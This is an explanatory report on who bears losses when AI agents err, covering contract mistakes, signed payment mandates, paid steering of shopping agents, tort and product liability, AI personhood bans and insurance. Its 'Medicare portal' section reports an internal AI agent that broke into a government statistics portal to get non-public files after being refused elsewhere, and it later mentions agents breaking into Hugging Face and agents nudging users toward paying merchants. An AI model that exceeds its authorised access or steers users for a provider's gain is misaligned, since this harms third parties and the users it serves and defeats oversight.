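The right covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If a customer's AI agent mistakenly orders ten suitcases, the customer did not make the error. If she mistakenly tells her agent to buy ten, she made the error, but in dealing with her own agent rather than the shop's. In both cases she would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is harder to use. A court will often hold her to the contract unless the shop caused the mistake or had reason to know about it. E-SIGN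 has no error rule of its own.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted for countries to adopt, deals more directly with agent actions that the user did not expect. Unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute actions, an automated system's action counts as the act of the person who used the system to carry it out. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

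A private customer's order for 400 suitcases might fail this test, because most shops would suspect an error. A booking for a flight on the wrong weekend would pass, because the airline has no reason to suspect one. The model law therefore gives a user some protection from absurd orders but very little from plausible ones, and only in countries that adopt the relevant article.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

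Both the law of mistake and the UNCITRAL test depend on what the other party knew. That is difficult to establish if the other party was also using a program and no person on either side was monitoring the transaction.

In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, lost its outside price data because of an oversight in its own systems. Most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. The trading firm B2C2 used a program that based its prices on other traders' orders. Maxime Boonen, who had designed the program, had included a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, for times when there were too few orders. Quoine's software then began to close the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. It bought about 309 Ether for them from B2C2 at roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin, and Quoine reversed the trades the next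 day.

B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers would never knowingly have paid such a price and B2C2 must have realised this. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected the argument by four votes to one. The programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the majority asked what the programmer, Boonen, had known or believed between writing the program and the time of the trades. Boonen had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 in a thin market. He had neither expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake nor set out to exploit such a mistake, so the contracts stood.

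Lord Mance dissented. He thought any honest trader who had known of the trades as they happened would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that leaving the trading to a computer should not entitle B2C2 to the profit. His approach is closer to the UNCITRAL test, which depends on what the other party should have known.

The majority's rule is difficult to apply to a current AI model, because no programmer chose the price it accepts. Suppose a dot finds a $3,000 laptop on sale for $30, writes in its log that the price is probably an error, and buys five. Neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI knows about it. If only human knowledge counted, users would benefit from not monitoring their agents.

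A human agent's knowledge normally counts as the principal's. The Calcutta moneylender Brahmo Dutt, for example, lost his money because his attorney knew that the borrower was under age. Courts could likewise treat what an AI agent records in its log as the user's knowledge, without deciding whether the program "knows" anything. This would probably be fairer to the shop than the rule in *Quoine*. It would also give providers a reason to keep less informative logs, so it would work best alongside a duty to keep informative ones.

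### A firm and its chatbot

The merchant's program can also make mistakes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt wanted to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply within 90 days for the airline's reduced bereavement fare. But under the policy on the airline's website, which the chatbot had linked to, customers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused his claim.

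In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another.

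The tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless about the accuracy of what its chatbot told customers, and ordered the airline to pay for the resulting loss. It did not hold the airline to a contract made by the chatbot, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But the reasoning is persuasive, since otherwise a company could avoid responsibility for false information by having a program provide it.

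Moffatt could show a screenshot of the conversation. When an airline's program negotiates with a customer's AI agent, perhaps nobody will see the conversation unless one of the programs keeps a reliable copy.

### What a signed mandate can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to provide such records. Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). The protocol turns the user's mandate into a digital document signed with a secret key, much as a wallet signs a cryptocurrency payment. If someone changes even one word, the signature no longer matches the document.

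In the version Google announced, a user who is present signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to act while she is away, she signs an intent mandate in advance, which might allow the agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for up to $150 each. Another record shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

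These documents can settle some common disputes. A user who signed for two tickets at $150 will struggle to convince her bank that she never authorised them. If the agent bought four, she can prove that it exceeded its mandate, and the merchant cannot alter the document to show that she authorised four.

Wagman points out that a signature cannot prove that the agent understood what the user wanted, acted in her interest or was free of outside incentives. It also cannot prove that the user read what she signed. Even if she did, the mandate may leave out important terms. If a mandate for a holiday sets only a $5,000 limit, a $4,900 trip to the wrong country complies with it.

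Wagman therefore wants mandates to include the user's priorities, acceptable trade-offs and when the agent must check with the user. Her example is an instruction to buy nothing nonrefundable without checking first. That is a good condition because a program can test it before paying. "Somewhere the children will enjoy" matters just as much to the user, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a hotel satisfies it.

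A detailed mandate can also weaken the user's bargaining position. If the airline's program can read that she will pay up to $1,800, the airline has no reason to offer her a fare of $1,500. Wagman says that others should be able to verify the limits without unnecessarily seeing the user's private instructions. For example, the airline might receive proof that a fare is within the limit, without the proof revealing the limit.

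### The $5,000 holiday

Wagman's main example is a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. The AI agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the holiday is not the one she asked for. Wagman finds that no rule yet determines who should bear such a loss.

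To compare the possible rules, suppose the flights cost $1,800 and are now worthless, changing the hotel costs $200 and adding checked bags costs $240, for a total loss of $2,240. The user had given the agent the correct dates, asked for a hotel within walking distance of the beach and said the fare had to include checked bags. The hotel had listed its true address, but the airline's program disclosed only through a link that the fare excluded checked bags.

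| Rule | User pays | Provider of the AI agent pays | Merchants pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user bears all losses | $2,240 | None | None |
| The provider bears losses from ignored instructions | None | $2,240 | None |
| The merchants refund the user | None | None | $2,240 |
| Whoever could have prevented each loss most cheaply | None | $2,000 | $240 |

Making the user pay is the simplest rule and the closest to OpenAI's general terms. Merchants can rely on the orders they receive, and users have a reason to give clear instructions. But this user did give clear instructions, and she cannot inspect the model or correct its reading of a calendar. Under this rule, she would pay for a mistake she had no practical way to prevent once she had delegated the booking.

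If the provider pays, the company that can improve the software has a reason to do so. It can also spread the cost. If one holiday in 500 went wrong by $2,240, a charge of about $4.50 per holiday would cover the losses, though not the cost of handling claims. However, some users might write careless instructions, or change their minds and claim to have asked for a different weekend. A signed mandate stating the dates would deal with most such false claims.

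Making merchants bear the whole loss would be a poor choice. The hotel described itself accurately and could not have known what the user had told her agent. Merchants who had to refund such bookings would raise their prices or refuse to deal with AI agents. Constantin notes that United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon already stops them from buying on its site.

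Wagman suggests the last rule, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a book on the economics of accident law. The provider could have prevented the flight loss by making its software compare the dates before paying, or by asking the user one question. It could have checked the distance from the hotel to the beach just as easily. The airline could have said in its offer that bags were not included. If the user had never mentioned the beach, she would have been the one who could most easily have prevented the $200 loss, by adding a few words.

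This gives the fairest result of the four, but someone has to investigate each mistake, and an investigation can easily cost more than $240. Wagman's own precedent suggests a way to avoid these investigations. When American card networks introduced cards with chips, they made whichever party had not adopted the technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud. They could check whether a shop's terminal was able to read a chip instead of investigating how careful the shop had been.

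Card networks or legislators could write similar rules for AI agents. The provider might pay if its agent made a nonrefundable purchase without asking or bought something that didn't match a date, place or price in the mandate. The merchant might pay if its program changed an offer without listing the change. The user would bear the remaining losses, including most purchases that just weren't to their taste. Such rules would produce a few unfair results, but everyone would know in advance how to avoid paying.

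The companies now writing the payment protocols are unlikely to agree by themselves on who should bear the loss. As Wagman observes, each would prefer that it fall on someone else, and users are not part of the discussion.

### When the platform earns money from merchants

So far the agent has been incompetent but has had no reason to prefer one hotel to another. That changes if its provider earns money from some of them. OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4 per cent of each sale, according to Fortune. At that rate, the provider would earn $96 on a $2,400 hotel booking, $72 on an $1,800 booking, and nothing from a hotel that had not signed up.

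OpenAI shelved Instant Checkout earlier in 2026 and takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but it sells advertising campaigns to businesses under its *Advertising Terms*. A user who sees only the agent's final choice has no good way to find out whether advertisers influence what dots buy, though the ad sales are not evidence that they do.

A provider can also favour a product through the questions its shopping assistant asks, without changing how it ranks products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this practice. Suppose a family wants a hotel, and one that pays the provider has a large pool but is far from the beach. The assistant asks how much the children like swimming pools and never asks about the beach. The parents answer truthfully, and a second program that has no information about the payment recommends the hotel because it fits their answers.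 The paper's tests use simulated shoppers and include cases in which the sponsored product really is the best one, so they don't show how often this happens to real customers. They do show that checking only the final recommendation can miss this kind of influence.

The usual safeguards are weak. *TourMart* (2026), a paper on AI travel agents, notes that companies add a short disclosure to every message, which their product teams try to make as inconspicuous as possible, and write internal rules that outsiders cannot audit. Companies also compare versions of the assistant by how many travellers book, but a message that steers a traveller to an unsuitable hotel with a high commission raises that number as much as one that finds her a better hotel.

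Marketplaces have their own interests in excluding outside agents. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging in to users' Amazon accounts at their request. The users' permission was not enough, because Amazon had not authorised the access. The case was on appeal in June. PYMNTS reports the concern that letting platforms block agents could protect their advertising revenue at the expense of consumer choice. Amazon can fairly answer that it has to deal with the complaints when an agent it does not control gets an order wrong, but a user who may only use the shop's own assistant has an agent that works for the seller.

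### Experiments with shopping agents

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how well shopping agents choose when nobody is paying them to favour a product. The researchers built a mock online shop called ACES, where each page showed eight products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure how each affected the AI model's choice.

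Some tests had one correct answer. When seven products were identical and the eighth was 1 per cent cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o more than 25 per cent. Failures fell sharply when the discount was 10 per cent. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 per cent of trials. The newest models in the study almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand.

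A small price difference costs the user little, but position had a large effect. The study's estimates imply that GPT-4.1, given eight identical products, would choose the one at the top left about 37 per cent of the time and the one at the bottom of the third column about 4 per cent. An unbiased model would choose each 12.5 per cent of the time. Other models preferred other columns. Telling a model to ignore position helped little, and the effect remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of data.

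Whoever arranges the page can therefore influence what the agent buys. All three main models were less likely to choose a product with a "sponsored" label, which gives platforms a reason to sell better positions instead of labelled advertisements. Sellers can also use another AI system to rewrite a product's description to appeal to AI buyers. This raised the product's market share significantly in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the model.

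In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues gave AI assistants to simulated customers and AI agents to simulated businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. Her assistant could search for restaurants, message their agents to ask about parking, receive proposals and pay. The researchers then compared what customers got with the best possible outcome.

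The leading models came close to that outcome when the search gave them ideal results, but did much worse as the market grew. They all tended to accept the first proposal they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. The assistants had instructions to serve their customers and earned nothing from the restaurants, so a duty of loyalty would not have corrected this, but a software rule requiring, say, three proposals before any payment might have done so.

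These figures describe models from 2025. Current models probably make fewer simple errors, since failures in the ACES tests declined with newer releases. The position bias may be more persistent. An update that improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's general ability switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a provider would need to repeat the test each time it changed the model.

*CAVEAT* (2026) offers a more realistic setting for such tests. Its simulated shops put the products they favour in sponsored slots and at the top of the default ranking, and add discount badges and low-stock warnings. None of the information is false, and the agent can re-sort or filter the results. This is a good test of loyalty in practice because an agent that accepts the default ranking serves the shop, even if no one has paid the agent's provider.

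### A duty of loyalty and its critics

Wagman proposes enforceable standards for whose interests a consumer's AI agent serves and how its provider discloses paid influence. Independent checks would test whether the agent followed the user's mandate. She compares these standards to the disclosure and best-interest duties of American brokers and financial advisers. Her proposal is less strict than the rule for trustees, who normally have to give up any unauthorised profit.

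One objection is that users may prefer a free agent that earns commissions to a loyal one that costs $20 a month. People already make that choice with comparison websites. This is a good argument against banning commissions, but not against requiring consent to them. A user might accept a 4 per cent commission if she knew about it, especially if the provider passed half of it on to her, but she cannot agree to one that the provider hides in its choice of questions.

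Another objection is that disloyalty would be impossible to prove, because the provider can always find a reason for recommending a particular hotel. This is less of a problem with software than with a human travel agent, because an auditor could give an AI agent the same request 1,000 times with the commission in place and 1,000 times without it. If the agent chose the paying hotel 400 times in the first set and 300 times in the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The audit would have to cover the whole conversation, including the questions the agent asks. Only the provider can switch the commission off, so the law would have to require it to cooperate.

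A harder objection is that loyalty to one user does not determine what she wants. When an agent books a family holiday, the parents may care about the price and the children about the beach. An agent that books the cheaper hotel has not betrayed anyone, and if courts treated every disappointing choice as disloyalty, the duty would become a guarantee of satisfaction. The duty should therefore cover hidden payments and conflicts of interest, and the rules on who bears a loss should cover ordinary mistakes.

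A duty on the provider would also not cover the marketplace that ranks the hotels or the airline whose program negotiates against the user. The airline's program is supposed to serve the airline. It should not lie or hide changes to an offer, but the user cannot expect it to tell her agent that a rival is cheaper. Her agent has to check that itself, and its loyalty to her is not enough if it accepts the first proposal.

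## Laws that place an AI agent's harms on people and firms

An AI agent can harm people who have never dealt with it. Unlike a family that ends up with the wrong holiday, these people did not choose the agent and have no contracts with the merchants.

Suppose a landlord pays a small firm to look after an empty office building. The firm sets up an AI agent, built on another company's model, to control the heating and water. The landlord tells the agent to stop the pipes from freezing. The agent opens a valve to keep the water moving, misreads a faulty sensor and leaves the valve open all night. The water does $300,000 of damage to the house next door. The neighbour could try to claim against the landlord (the user), the firm that deployed the agent, or the company that developed the model.

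### What the neighbour has to prove

The most obvious claim for someone harmed by an AI agent is negligence. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, a claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link and actual damage. In its example, a company sells navigation software for self-driving cars without testing how it handles construction zones, and a car speeds up at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win by showing that a reasonable company would have run the tests.

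The landlord made a sensible request, so the neighbour probably has no case against him unless he ignored a flood alert. Her claim against the firm is stronger if it gave the agent control of the valve without an automatic shut-off. The developer is the hardest of the three to sue because it may not have known that anyone would use its model to run plumbing, and it has most of the evidence about how the model behaves.

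The developer can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular chain of errors. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that courts should not excuse developers just because the causal path was new or obscure. This is sensible if the general danger was obvious. For example, a developer can foresee that an agent controlling a valve might cause a flood, even without foreseeing the reasoning that leads to it.

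Vicarious liability, which makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs, helps the neighbour if a human employee was at fault. If the firm's technician carelessly forgot to connect the shut-off, the firm pays even if its managers did everything properly. But if only the agent made a mistake, the firm has no employee's wrong to answer for, because the agent is not a legal person. It is also unclear who the agent's "employer" would be. Clifford Chance point out that it could be the company that created the AI, the programmer or the person who gave the prompt.

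Legislators could make a firm liable when its agent's conduct would have been careless in a human. If an agent left a valve open all night, the firm would pay, because a human caretaker who did the same would be careless. This would be a new rule, and courts would have to decide how to apply a human standard to mistakes no human would make.

In a product liability claim, the neighbour has to prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If she claims the design was defective, she often also has to show that a safer design was practicable, which can require much the same evidence as negligence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. She would then only have to show that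 the model departed from what it should have been and that the bad data led to the open valve.

### Who pays the $300,000

If both the firm and the developer were careless, a court might put 60 per cent of the blame on the firm and 40 per cent on the developer. Under some rules, the neighbour can collect the whole $300,000 from either of them, and whichever pays can then recover the other's share. Under other rules, each owes her only its own share, so if the firm is insolvent, she can collect only $120,000 from the developer.

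The table leaves out the landlord, who did nothing wrong, and the firm's other creditors. The middle columns show who ends up paying if everyone can afford to, and the last column shows what the neighbour loses if the firm has only $50,000.

| Situation | Firm pays | Developer pays | Neighbour's loss if the firm has $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the firm or its employee was careless | $300,000 | None | $250,000 |
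| Both were careless, and each owes her the whole sum | $180,000 | $120,000 | None |
| Both were careless, and each owes her only its share | $180,000 | $120,000 | $130,000 |
| The model was defective, and only the developer is liable | None | $300,000 | None |
| Nobody was careless and nothing was defective | None | None | $300,000 |
| The firm is liable without fault and has no insurance | $300,000 | None | $250,000 |
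| The firm is liable without fault and fully insured | $300,000, through its insurer | None | None |

In the second row, the developer has to make up the missing money. It pays $250,000, although its share of the blame was worth $120,000, and its claim against the firm for the other $130,000 is worthless. This is hard on the developer, but otherwise that loss would fall on the neighbour, who did nothing wrong.

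The contract between the firm and the developer may change who finally pays. Suppose the firm pays the neighbour the full $300,000 and then claims the developer's $120,000 share, but their contract caps the developer's liability at the $2,000 the firm has paid in fees. If the cap is valid, the firm recovers only $2,000. The neighbour never agreed to the cap, so it doesn't limit what she can claim from the developer.

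### State laws against AI personhood

None of these claims treats the AI agent as the defendant. Some American states have gone further and barred AI from becoming a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022. Its statute, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), also covers animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but does not affect companies. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising the legal personhood of AI, land, weather or a body of water, among other things. A Utah court therefore could not give a river the status that the Whanganui has in New Zealand.

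Tennessee took a narrower approach in April 2026 by excluding AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" in its statutes, according to FastDemocracy (2025). North Dakota often appears on lists of states with a ban, but its legislators removed the prohibition from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person" (Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*).

Some sponsors had motives other than compensating victims. Liebman recounts that the sponsor of Idaho's first bill on the subject warned of orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Oklahoma's sponsor was more concerned with liability and wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed that bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

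The bans make little difference to the neighbour, because courts already do not accept an AI agent as a defendant and a ban doesn't tell her which human or firm to sue. A ban does prevent a developer from, in future, having its agent recognised as a person, giving it $10,000 and telling victims to sue the agent. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan makes the related point that personhood alone would give a victim a defendant to name in a lawsuit, but that defendant would have no representative and no assets.

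In his Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost objects that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new science. He suggests that legislators could keep the ban but require its renewal after ten years. That would still stop companies from blaming their software today. In June 2026, the Nonhuman Rights Project's legal challenge to Utah's law was pending.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

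The Ohio General Assembly's proposed *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI system from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything associated with the system would belong to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. This rule is easy to apply to Truth Terminal, since Andy Ayrey built the bot and controlled its wallet. But if the agent in the office building had a wallet for paying plumbers, the developer, the firm and perhaps the landlord could all claim the money.

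AI systems could not serve as company directors, officers or managers either, and any such appointment would be void.

The bill makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm from an AI system, even if someone misused the system. The landlord directed the agent and the firm employed it, so the neighbour might have a claim against both. This provision doesn't mention carelessness, so a court could read it as imposing liability without fault. But another provision treats poor supervision as possible negligence, which would add little if owners were already liable without fault. The developer would be liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions caused the harm.

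The bill also deals with firms set up to be unable to pay. Normally the neighbour could not reach the personal assets of the firm's owners, but under the bill she could try if she proved that someone had intentionally underfunded the firm to evade liability. That would not help her against an honest firm that had only $50,000.

Ohio's *House Bill 469* was still pending in June 2026. It had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and its opponents included the industry group TechNet.

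### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule is in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and comes from AB 316, which became law in October 2025. It does not address whether an AI system can be a legal person.

The firm therefore can't escape liability by showing that the agent opened the valve on its own. The neighbour still has to prove negligence or a defect. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill is largely preemptive because no court had tested the autonomy defence. Air Canada had come close to raising that defence in British Columbia over its chatbot.

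TechNet warned that the bill could impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, by excluding arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text addresses most of this objection because it still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The firm could therefore blame the maker of the faulty sensor.

That compromise bars the firm from arguing that the agent decided for itself, but lets it argue that no reasonable firm could have foreseen the decision. The two arguments will be hard to separate, because a good lawyer will recast the first as the second. The law will do more for victims if judges ask whether the type of damage was foreseeable, as *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* recommends, than if they ask whether anyone could have predicted the agent's reasoning.

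### The European rules on defective software

The European Union has gone further than California for some kinds of harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable regardless of fault. It applies to products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

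If the flood happened in France, the neighbour could claim against the small firm as well as the developer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, even if another company supplied the model. The developer would also be liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. Each could owe her the full amount, and neither could use a contract term to reduce it. If the developer were outside the EU, she could also claim against whoever imported the defective model.

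The directive makes the defect easier to prove. Once the neighbour has a plausible case, a court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, and if they refuse, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. A valve left open all night may count as such a malfunction. The defendants may rebut these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

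But the directive covers only human victims, and only death, injury, property damage and data loss. It excludes property used exclusively for business and data used for professional purposes. If the water had ruined a company's warehouse instead of a home, the company would have no claim under the directive.

Purely financial losses, the kind an AI agent with a wallet is most likely to cause, are also excluded. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses themselves. Anyone who loses money in this way has to rely on contract, negligence or banking law.

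In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people who had to prove fault to obtain evidence and let courts presume some of what they had to prove. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

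Members of the European Parliament argued over the decision a year later. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Her answer is incomplete because the AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm and does not determine who compensates a victim.

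Van Sparrentak also wants the new law to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap there, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says politicians are concerned that companies' experiments can harm people and businesses who are not fully protected.

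### The Medicare portal

An experiment of this kind caused the first known incident of its type in Australia. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files.

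Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address the public uses to report security problems. Staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. According to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026), the government made the breach public that month, and the prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

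The Australian government knows that OpenAI is the party to hold responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that any claim must first establish which AI caused the harm, and that this is unusually hard because AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge. In this case OpenAI could identify the agent because it had built it, run it and kept the records. No small intermediary is involved that could share the blame or go bankrupt, and a court or regulator can order OpenAI to hand over evidence, repair the damage and change how it runs its agents.

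Even so, knowing who operated the agent does not guarantee compensation. The government would have to prove a breach of duty and a loss, which might be mostly the cost of investigating and securing the portal. OpenAI could answer that the portal had a weakness. In a Californian court, it could not argue in its defence that the agent had acted autonomously, but it could still dispute whether the break-in was foreseeable. That argument will be weaker if there is another break-in, because OpenAI now knows its agents can do this.

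The European directive would not help a government agency in the same position, because only human beings can claim compensation under it. A patient whose private records were destroyed might have a claim, but OpenAI could reply that the agent was internal and never placed on the market.

The delay is also a problem. The agency did not know it had a claim until OpenAI told it, and a less careful operator might never have looked. A duty to report incidents promptly would help, but only if it covered unauthorised access. Ohio's bill would not have applied here because it requires a report only after serious injury, death or major property damage.

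### When someone hijacks the agent

The OpenAI agent broke into the portal without an outsider telling it to. In other cases a criminal takes over someone else's agent, as an intruder did with AIXBT. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Adrian McCullagh concludes that a developer or deployer is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct contributed to the risk, especially through poor security or a failure of control.

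Suppose a hacker takes over the agent in the office building and opens the valve. If the firm had never changed the password "admin", the neighbour has a good negligence claim, because a password is meant to keep intruders out. If the firm's security was reasonable, a court may treat the hacker's crime as an independent cause of the flood, so that the firm is not legally considered to have caused it. The hacker still owes her $300,000, but she probably can't find him.

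McCullagh points out that hacking also makes negligence harder to infer. Courts sometimes apply a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets them treat an accident as evidence of negligence if such accidents don't normally happen without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. If a hacker may have controlled a firm's agent, the firm can deny that it was in control.

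California's new rule doesn't help the neighbour here, because a defendant who blames a hacker is not blaming the AI's autonomy. The European directive is better for her, because a security weakness can count as a defect and a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when a third party also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer would have to pay in full and try to recover the money from the hacker. But if the product was reasonably secure and the hacker found a new way in, there may be no defect. McCullagh thinks the present rules leave victims of hacked AI systems without an adequate remedy, and that this supports considering strict liability or compulsory insurance.

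### Strict liability and insurance

The main reason for strict liability is that someone like the neighbour cannot protect herself. She did not choose the agent, could not inspect it and gained nothing from it. A negligence rule also gives firms no reason to consider the accidents that remain after they have taken reasonable care. Suppose an agent saves a firm $240 a year compared with an equally careful human caretaker who almost never causes a flood. If the agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $300,000 flood, the expected damage is $300 a year, which is more than it saves. A careful firm will still use the agent under a negligence rule, because the neighbours pay for the floods. Under strict liability the firm would have to pay for them, so it would keep the caretaker.

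Strict liability that applies only to AI can also lead firms to choose the more dangerous option. Suppose instead that the caretaker has a two in 1,000 chance of causing the same flood without being careless. Using the agent would then halve the number of floods. But the firm would have to pay for every flood the agent caused and none of the caretaker's blameless ones, so it might choose the caretaker. Legislators should therefore hesitate to impose strict liability where AI agents are clearly safer than the people they replace, unless the same rule applies to those people.

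Legislators may also be unable to foresee enough to write good rules now. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design a complete framework from scratch, and that it would be better for courts to update agency law case by case. This approach suits disputes between users and merchants, who have chosen to deal with one another. It is slower to help strangers, because some of them must suffer losses and pay for lawsuits before the law becomes clear.

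Under strict liability without insurance, the neighbour would still get only $50,000 from a firm that has nothing more. Compulsory insurance would cover the rest of the loss. At a one in 1,000 risk, the premium would be $300 a year plus the insurer's costs. The insurer could offer a discount to firms that install an automatic shut-off, and charge much less for an agent that only drafts letters. Under the scheme Clifford Chance favour, victims of a deployer that followed approved procedures would receive compensation without having to prove fault.

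Insurers need to know how often such accidents happen before they can set a premium. Clifford Chance warn that a lack of information has already made some cyber incidents uninsurable, and concede that their scheme would take years to set up and need international coordination. Reporting duties would help provide this information, and starting with the most dangerous agents would also help. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He did so after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

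Strict liability for agents that control dangerous equipment is usually best placed on the firm that deploys them. The developer may not know that its model is running a valve, but the firm knows what the agent can do and where, and can buy insurance that matches the risk. If the model is defective, the insurer can recover its payout from the developer, and it can much more easily afford the experts needed to prove the defect than an injured neighbour could. That claim would be worth little if the firm's contract capped the developer's liability at $2,000, so legislators would also have to limit such caps.

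## Companies run by AI: Argentina's bill and the algorithmic corporation

The firm that deploys an AI agent is usually a company, and a company's shareholders do not normally have to pay its debts. If AI agents run the whole company, there may not even be a careless employee or manager for a victim to sue. A bill before Argentina's Senate would recognise such companies. Two law professors and a philosopher have designed a new type of company for AI managers.

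### How a company owns things and acts

Suppose Ana invests $50,000 in a company that rents out bicycles. The company owns the bicycles, and Ana owns shares in the company. If she fails to repay a personal loan, the bank can take her shares but not the bicycles. This protection, which the Roman *peculium* lacked, is an example of asset partitioning. If the company fails to pay its mechanic, he can claim the bicycles but not Ana's car, because she has limited liability.

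A company cannot sign a lease itself, so people sign for it. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint managers, and managers hire staff. The directors owe fiduciary duties to the company, which can sue them for disloyalty.

Ana can already let an AI agent set prices, order bicycles and answer customers, as long as she remains the director and supervises it. Giving the agent her seat on the board is harder. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires directors to be human, as Arbel and colleagues note. A program cannot owe a director's duties or pay damages for breaching them, so if programs filled the whole board, the company would have no director to sue for disloyalty.

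AI management also makes it harder to tell whether a company has agreed to something. A supplier who doubts a human manager's authority can ask who appointed her. If the manager is one of forty copies of the same model, each with different instructions, the supplier may not be able to tell which copy has authority.

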